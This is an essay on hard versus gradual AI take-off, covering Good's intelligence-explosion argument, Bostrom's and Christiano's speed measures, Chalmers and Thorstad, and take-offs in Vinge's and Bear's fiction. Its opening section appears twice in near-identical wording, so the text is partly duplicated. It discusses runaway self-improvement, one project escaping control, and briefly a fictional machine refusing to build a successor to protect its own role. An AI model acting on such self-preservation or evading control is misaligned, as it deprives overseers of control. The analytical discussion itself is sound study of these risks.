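# Hard take-off versus gradual progress: the intelligence explosion in argument and fiction

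## What a hard take-off is and how its speed is measured

A hard take-off is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, days or months, with little warning. In a soft take-off, the same change takes years or longer, and people can watch the stages in between. Both end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The debate over which kind to expect goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

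Most versions of the idea depend on a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work in which people write code, choose experiments, run them on large amounts of computing hardware ("compute") and interpret the results. An AI that can do part of this work speeds up the development of the next AI, which can do more of it, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the time each cycle takes is the generation time. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic adds that nobody has achieved this yet and that it is not inevitable. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any stage at which AI helps to build better AI.

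GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. If better algorithms alone drive it, with no new hardware, it is a software intelligence explosion. The paper's case for a runaway loop starts with the number of people who work on the most advanced AI, which is only in the thousands. Because software is easy to copy, automating their jobs could add the equivalent of millions more workers. GovAI is an AI governance institute, and the paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

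The self-improvement loop alone does not guarantee a hard take-off. If each gain takes more effort than the last, self-improvement can go on for decades without exploding. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out that a hard take-off does not need the loop either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of hard take-off, has come to think that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce a big enough leap before self-improvement does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known proponent of what he called "slow" take-off, nevertheless thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

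### Fast, sudden and concentrated

That last pairing sounds like a contradiction because people run three questions together. The first is how long the passage takes. The second is about discontinuity, meaning whether ability at some point jumps well above its earlier trend. The third is about locality, meaning whether the gains stay inside one project or spread through the world as they arrive.

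The AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA treats speed and discontinuity as separate properties, since very fast progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can depend on a surprise breakthrough. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

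Over the last 10,000 years, world output has roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but it lies on the same curve as earlier growth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classifies such growth as fast but continuous. The essay counts progress as discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth, visible as a jump in AI's ability or in the rate at which that ability changes.

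Some technologies have improved gradually and others abruptly. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and the arquebus, the musket and the rifle each improved on what came before, so progress looked smooth even when it sped up. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump, because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until everything it needs is in place. The essay concludes that recursive self-improvement does not by itself put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons, because an AI slightly below human level should be able to speed up research only slightly less than a human-level one. A jump would also require a threshold below which self-improvement dies out and above which it keeps going. Christiano and Yudkowsky later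 disagreed mainly about whether such a threshold exists.

I think the word "slow" is the most common source of confusion for newcomers to this literature. Christiano used it for a smooth take-off, which may well reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains that if progress is smooth, useful AI contributes to AI research early, whereas a sudden take-off implies that AI contributed little to research until near the end.

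## What a hard take-off is and how its speed is measured

A hard take-off is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, days or months, with little warning. A soft take-off takes years or longer, and people can watch the stages in between. Both end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The debate over which kind to expect goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

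Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work. People write code, choose experiments, run them on large stocks of computing hardware ("compute") and interpret the results. An AI that can do part of this work speeds up the making of the next AI, which can do a larger part of it, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the time each cycle takes is the generation time. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic adds that nobody has built such a system yet and that it is not inevitable. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any stage at which AI helps to build better AI.

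*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), published by the AI governance institute GovAI, describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It was written by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Automating AI research could start a runaway loop because only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and software that does their jobs could easily be copied to add the equivalent of millions more, according to the paper. If better algorithms alone drive the explosion, with no new hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

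A self-improvement loop can run for decades without causing an explosion if each gain takes sufficiently more effort than the last. A hard take-off can also happen without the loop, as AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of hard take-off, has come to think that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce a big enough leap before self-improvement does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted what he called a "slow" take-off but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

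### Fast, sudden and concentrated

Christiano's position sounds contradictory only because people confuse three questions. The first is how long the transition takes. The second, discontinuity, is whether ability at some point jumps well above its earlier trend. The third, locality, is whether the gains stay inside one project or spread through the world as they arrive.

The AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA treats speed and discontinuity as separate properties, since very fast progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can depend on a surprise breakthrough. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates fast but continuous progress with the face of Mount Everest. Every point on it is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but the face is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

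World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. On a scale of millennia, the industrial revolution seems to come out of nowhere, yet it lies on the same curve as earlier growth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that aims to distinguish fast progress from discontinuous progress, counts such growth as fast but continuous. It counts progress as discontinuous only if there is a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden jump in AI's ability or in the rate at which that ability changes.

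Some technologies have developed gradually and others abruptly. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and they improved step by step through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle, so progress looked smooth even when it sped up. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump, because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until every necessary condition is met.

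According to the essay, recursive self-improvement does not by itself put AI in the same class as the bomb. An AI slightly below human level should be able to speed up research slightly less than a human-level one. A jump also requires a threshold below which self-improvement dies out and above which it keeps going. Christiano and Yudkowsky later argued at length over whether such a threshold exists.

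The word "slow" has caused confusion because Christiano used it for a smooth take-off, which may well reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. The reason, according to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, is that if progress is smooth, useful AI starts contributing to AI research early, whereas a sudden take-off tends to mean that AI contributed little to research until near the end.

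The classic disagreement about locality is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected a more gradual advance spread across many projects. Speed also affects locality. If the loop packs several years of progress into a few months, a company three months ahead of its rivals may soon be years ahead, which is why GovAI warns that modest leads could become decisive.

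### Measuring by the clock

The simplest measure of a take-off's speed is elapsed time. In a conference talk, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) described a soft take-off as one that takes years, with people possibly disagreeing about exactly when it began and ended. A hard take-off takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". These definitions leave a wide gap between four days and several years. Later usage has partly filled it, with the wiki of the forum LessWrong using "hard" for anything from minutes to months.

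In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of take-off. A fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The take-off begins when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence and ends only when a single system has surpassed the whole of human civilisation.

Speed matters because people mostly find and fix a machine's flaws after releasing it. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. In a fast take-off, developers might have to fix every such flaw before release, since the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

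Bostrom also offered a formula for what sets the speed:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort, from people and machines together, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on this chapter of the book, collects Bostrom's examples. Better diet and public health raise human intelligence with steeply diminishing returns, so their recalcitrance is high and rising. Recalcitrance may be low for a program that already works and only needs more hardware, because a project can buy the hardware.

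Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. A human-level machine would first attract money and talent. Later the project would reach what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. The reading-group notes show how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes searching 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect so weak that it would take a very long time to matter.

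Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely because he expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall. The notes accept the formula as true by definition but find weak support for his assumptions about its inputs. He had in mind some easy gains, such as letting a new human-level AI read the whole internet, but developers would probably have used up some of these on the way to human level. The history of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on much of the public internet long before they could do a researcher's job.

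Bostrom's formula is useful for sorting arguments about speed, but nobody can calculate a speed from it. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and that the outcome depends on how recalcitrance behaves. If recalcitrance stays constant while the system contributes more and more to its own improvement, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion.

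The start and end of a take-off are also hard to define. The AI forecaster Cotra (2026) complains in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that "human-level" and "superintelligence" are both slippery terms. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists half a dozen events that people have in mind when they give a date, including the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He grants that self-improvement has no single starting moment. Two people can therefore agree about every event and still report take-offs of different lengths, because they measure between different points.

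### Measuring by output

Christiano's test, from 2018, avoids these hazy terms by measuring world economic output. A take-off is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow take-off would be rapid by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 per cent.

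AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same ratio to the past and found two times when output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in a period four times as long. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The other falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution does not qualify. A fast take-off in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though figures for prehistoric output are too sparse to be strong evidence.

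A take-off can pass as slow on this test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with simple arithmetic. In its example, human workers produce 1 unit a year throughout, and AI, a perfect substitute for them, triples its output annually. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI produces 3 and the total is 4, so the economy has doubled in one year. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was about 0.01, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, and the take-off would be slow by Christiano's definition. Yet annual growth over those years is about 2, 7, 20 and then 50 per cent, followed by 100 per cent in the next, and in the second year it would still have looked like a healthy boom.

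Yudkowsky objects to using economic output to measure take-off speed at all. He argues that regulation and slow adoption hold the economy near its trend, so an AI able to design a vaccine in an hour would change little while approval still took months. He expects growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence acts, by which time the statistics would no longer be useful.

Some economists who reject his conclusion share the premise. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. At 5 per cent, output takes about 14 years to double. AI could far surpass human ability in that time without producing either of the doublings that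 Christiano's test compares, so the test could not show whether take-off was fast or slow.

The slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate the speed at which AI's capabilities grow from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. Other measures fall between the two. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Christiano now expects faster change than the word "slow" suggests. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government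 within a year, if nothing slows development.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI reaches human level at the start of 2030 and superintelligence follows at the end of 2031. World output grows by 3 per cent a year through 2030 and by 5 per cent in 2031, then doubles during 2032 as the superintelligence is put to use. The transition takes two years, so it is soft by Vinge's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. By Christiano's definition it is fast, because output grows by only about 15 per cent in the four years before the doubling.

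If the AI and the dates stay the same but weaker systems spread through the economy earlier, output might grow by 20 per cent a year from 2028 to 2031, which is slightly more than a doubling. The take-off then becomes slow by Christiano's test, which depends on how useful the weaker AI was beforehand. Vinge's and Bostrom's classifications don't change, because their tests depend on how long the last stretch took.

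If that last stretch took only three days, after the same four-year boom, the take-off would be fast by Bostrom's definition but still slow by Christiano's. It would meet only part of Vinge's definition, because three days is within his 100 hours but a doubling of the world economy is a fairly obvious precursor. In every version of the scenario, the figures would be the same whether one company or fifty held the superintelligence, so locality needs a separate measure.

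## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good made his argument twice, first in the closing pages of *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report on an early type of artificial neural network. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

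In the same pages, Good gives a reason to expect an abrupt change that doesn't depend on machines designing machines. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His guess about critical size now looks wrong, because language models were useful to many people long before they could do a researcher's job.

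### The 1965 passage

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few lines and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
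4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is sound if people built the first such machine. A machine that is better at design than any human could design one better than the best humans can make, and therefore better than itself, since humans made it. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good never says the process repeats, although the explosion depends on it.

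Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this proviso when they quote him. It affects whether people would benefit from an explosion, not whether one would happen. It is also hard to meet, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they had control of it.

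Good answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought, without explaining the figure, that anyone who could build one could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

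The definition in step 1 leaves open whether anybody will build such a machine. Good forecast that one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. Neither forecast came true. He was more accurate about the design, expecting a very large artificial neural net that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, although he also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect its neurons.

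### Better machines without an explosion

A late arrival doesn't damage the argument. Its weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Suppose a machine of ability 100 builds one of ability 110, which builds one of 115, which builds one of 117.5, with each gain half the last. After *n* generations, ability is 120 − 20/2ⁿ, which keeps rising but never reaches 120. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but there is no intelligence explosion.

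Good defines his first machine as one that already far surpasses every human intellectually, so it would leave human intelligence far behind even if it never designed another machine. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has compared Good's argument to Anselm's proof of the existence of God, which also starts from a definition.

Good therefore needs a further premise, that the gains don't shrink too quickly. It would be enough for every gain to exceed some fixed positive amount, but ability can grow without limit even if the gains shrink towards zero. If ability starts at 100 and the first gain is 10, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, it eventually passes any level, but it takes 12,367 generations to reach 200. So a hard take-off also needs a premise about how long the generations take.

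One way to supply it is to have the machines speed up as they improve. If each generation of AI designs processors that double its speed, the first doubling might take two years, the second a year, and the third six months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. This "speed explosion" is separate from an intelligence explosion. In the halving example, infinitely many generations could pass in those four years without any machine reaching 120, though the later ones would think extremely fast.

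### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to turn Good's few lines into an argument with every premise in view. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

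1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument carries the condition "absent defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, but the argument would be just as sound if the take-off lasted fifty years, so it supports superintelligence without establishing a hard take-off.

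He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because improving some methods doesn't lead to greater intelligence. Getting better at sexual reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children, and making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. But programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so a human-level AI made in one of these ways should soon have a better successor.

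The third premise is Good's, but Chalmers adds a minimum increase in intelligence at each step, which Good left out. He defines δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and requires each later machine to exceed its own creator by at least δ. If the creator has ability 100 and the first AI+ has 110, δ is 10, so a machine with ability 115 doesn't qualify as the next in the series.

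The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, nevertheless objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the fixed δ rules out such a series. This is logically correct, but defining δ as fixed doesn't ensure that the next machine gets built. A defender of the argument must still show that each machine will be able to make one that is better by the full δ.

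That claim rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. The thesis is false in the halving example, since a gain of 10 per cent is followed by one of about 4.5 per cent. Chalmers gives a similar case, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to gains of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. If that pattern continued for ever, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

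The thesis has to hold only until systems reach superintelligence. If that means 100 times human ability and each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough. The thesis also has to hold only for some class of systems that people can build. These restrictions make the argument much harder to refute by pointing to ultimate physical limits.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone will believe this, although the wording follows Good's almost line by line. Chalmers thinks the parody fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better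 may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because the capacity of the human brain probably brings diminishing returns. AI design may well be different, but the form of the argument can't show that it is.

### The choice of scale

All of these numbers also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes a similar point, that exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on its logarithm. A change of scale can also turn slowing growth into exponential growth. If the machines of ability 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 are each scored by dividing 20 by their distance from 120, the scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so ability doubles every generation on the new scale.

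So a ceiling of 120 is a problem for Good's argument only if the difference between 100 and 120 is small in some way that people care about. To address this, Chalmers considers particular abilities instead of general intelligence. He needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that rises with it, such as the ability to do science. Whether the second does rise with the first must be determined case by case, and he thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness.

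### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. He finds the first two unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum, and considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. Correlation obstacles would let a machine keep getting better at programming without getting much better at anything else.

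Manifestation obstacles are cases where the capacity exists but nobody uses it. A war or an energy shortage might get in the way, people might ban the work, or an AI+ might decide, like the machine in Good's story, that creating a successor was not in its interests. Chalmers considers a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent AI of this kind, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

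### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes how fast and how far they would improve after that. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes his opponents to predict growth that keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth may not be fast enough. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty years. Many proponents therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad points out that world population seemed to grow hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and that in a famous model from 1960 it became infinite by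 2026. Growth has slowed since, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow instead. The one with the most data behind it is that good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. An AI may be better at research than people are, but it would still have to work on the harder problems that remain.

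The chip figures support him less than they seem to. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled every two years and so grew about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. In a self-improvement loop, the product itself does the research. If research effort had grown even a thousandth as much as chip capacity, it would have far outpaced the rise in difficulty. The same calculation looks much less promising for drug research. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't settle by itself whether an explosion would occur. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than difficulty, which economists' growth models try to estimate.

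Thorstad next points to bottlenecks. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole runs only ten times faster. Some parts of AI development, such as mining materials and building chip factories, will be very hard to speed up. This is a good argument against unlimited progress, but a tenfold speed-up is still not reassuring, because it would fit a decade of research into each year.

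He also points to physical constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risks overheating the chip, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply to hardware, so they are a much weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion, though algorithms must have limits too.

His last reason is that performance rises more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Transistor counts grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument again depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points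 multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad can reply that his opponents should then name a measure on which intelligence does grow exponentially, which Good never did, and explain why growth on that measure would bring the powers they predict.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad's strongest argument is that defenders of the growth assumption have given little support for it. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis, for example, is a remark about Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average human would have designed nothing important.

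Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And the machines Turing designed arguably couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't include even one full cycle of improvement. These objections seem right. Chalmers himself claimed only "some plausibility" for proportionality and said he had no knockdown argument.

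In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defends the argument with a formula in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get hyperbolic growth, he supposes that a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. Capacity is then growing in proportion to its own level, so improvement must be getting easier as the system gets better. Once the system also supplies the effort, its growth rate is proportional to the square of its capacity. In Bostrom's example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

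Thorstad replies that neither half of the supposition fits the history of Moore's law, to which Bostrom appeals. Effort rose eighteenfold instead of staying constant, and doubling the number of transistors is not the same as doubling intelligence. After these corrections, improvement appears to have been getting harder. Bostrom also expects easy gains from faster hardware, larger collections of data and improvements to the first brain emulation. Thorstad grants that all of these may happen, but sees no reason why they should continue for long enough to produce a superintelligence. He thinks the suggestion that one clever software insight could be enough only restates the original hope.

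### How large a rise would matter

Defenders of Good can accept much of this and defend a weaker claim. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", in which it becomes infinite in finite time. Proof that growth must stop somewhere rules out only the singularity. Ord makes the same point about hyperbolic models. Growth will probably stop before the date when the equation reaches infinity, but if it levels off many orders of magnitude above where it began, the model may have described nearly all of the rise correctly.

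Ability can rise a great deal even if returns diminish. If each gain in the halving example were 99 per cent of the one before, instead of half, the first machine would still have ability 100 and the second 110, and returns would still diminish at every step, but the ceiling would be 1,100 instead of 120. Thorstad's evidence that returns diminish doesn't establish which of these series AI research resembles.

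Even if there were a limit to how intelligent each machine could be, machines could still become faster and more numerous. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Its ideas might be no better than theirs, but its effects would still be close to those of a superintelligence.

Whether copies add up in this way is disputed. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, assumes in its default case that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. When his co-author presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that human researchers each bring new ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI are identical. The co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating one talented engineer, Ava. Her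 copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and a company that hired different people instead would soon run out of candidates as good as she is. The commenter answered that a few copies might work well, but a large company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. Both are probably partly right. If copies add less because they think alike, the loop would slow but not necessarily stop.

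The same paper separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad's paper gives a partial answer, which is that if powerful AI emerges more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and society has time to react, so anyone who drops the claim of very fast growth needs a stronger argument that one system could end up in control. A large finite rise is therefore most alarming if it is also quick. In the series with a ceiling of 1,100, ability reaches 1,000 after 230 generations. At one generation a month this takes about 19 years, which is a soft take-off by any of the usual definitions, and at one a day it takes less than eight months.

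## Sudden, slow and blocked take-offs in Vinge, Bear and Stross

Good expected machines to design better machines, but he didn't explain how long each round would take. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) gave a reason to expect the rounds to get shorter. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, but people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. Machines that run such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including the creation of even more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale".

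Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", and he thought it could happen in four ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to those dates in a later talk.

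He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. The human era would be over a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two later.

According to Vinge, science fiction writers noticed the problem early because they try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to put superhuman beings millions of years in the future, but they came to feel "an opaque wall across the future" as their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable within decades.

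Vinge used stories to explain how fast the change might be. In 1993 he cited Greg Bear's "Blood Music" as a picture of major changes happening within hours. When he defined hard and soft take-offs in 2005, he used "Blood Music" as his example of a hard take-off and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as one of his examples of a soft one. Two of Vinge's own novels depict another hard take-off and a future in which no take-off ever happens.

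### Two take-offs that last days or less

Bear published "Blood Music" as a novelette in 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. Its hero, the biotechnologist Vergil Ulam, turns the DNA inside living cells into a computer. In the novel, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Blood Music*, his cells are already as intelligent as mice when his boss orders him to stop. Ulam saves the experiment by injecting himself with them. They spread through his body and recruit its other cells, forming what Hawley (2019), in *Blood Music*, calls a thinking community. A man named Milligan kills Ulam to prevent an epidemic, but the transformation still spreads rapidly across the continent.

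This take-off is fast because the cells make their own hardware out of flesh. A human body has about 35 trillion cells, the number one cell would produce in 45 doublings. If the intelligent cells doubled every 20 minutes, as the fastest-growing bacteria can, they would fill a body in 15 hours. At one doubling a day, they would need more than six weeks. So Vinge's "hours" are possible only if the cells multiply about as fast as bacteria. The supply of living matter limits them, and a reader at Classics of Science Fiction's *Group Read 27* (2022) notes that ultraviolet light can kill them.

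Vinge's definition of a hard take-off also requires that there be no obvious precursors. Mouse-level intelligence in a dish is a fairly obvious precursor, but only Ulam and his employer can see it. A take-off can therefore surprise the public even if the laboratory has had plenty of warning. The biology applies less readily to AI, because chips come from factories that take years to build. An equally sudden AI take-off would have to run on computers that already exist.

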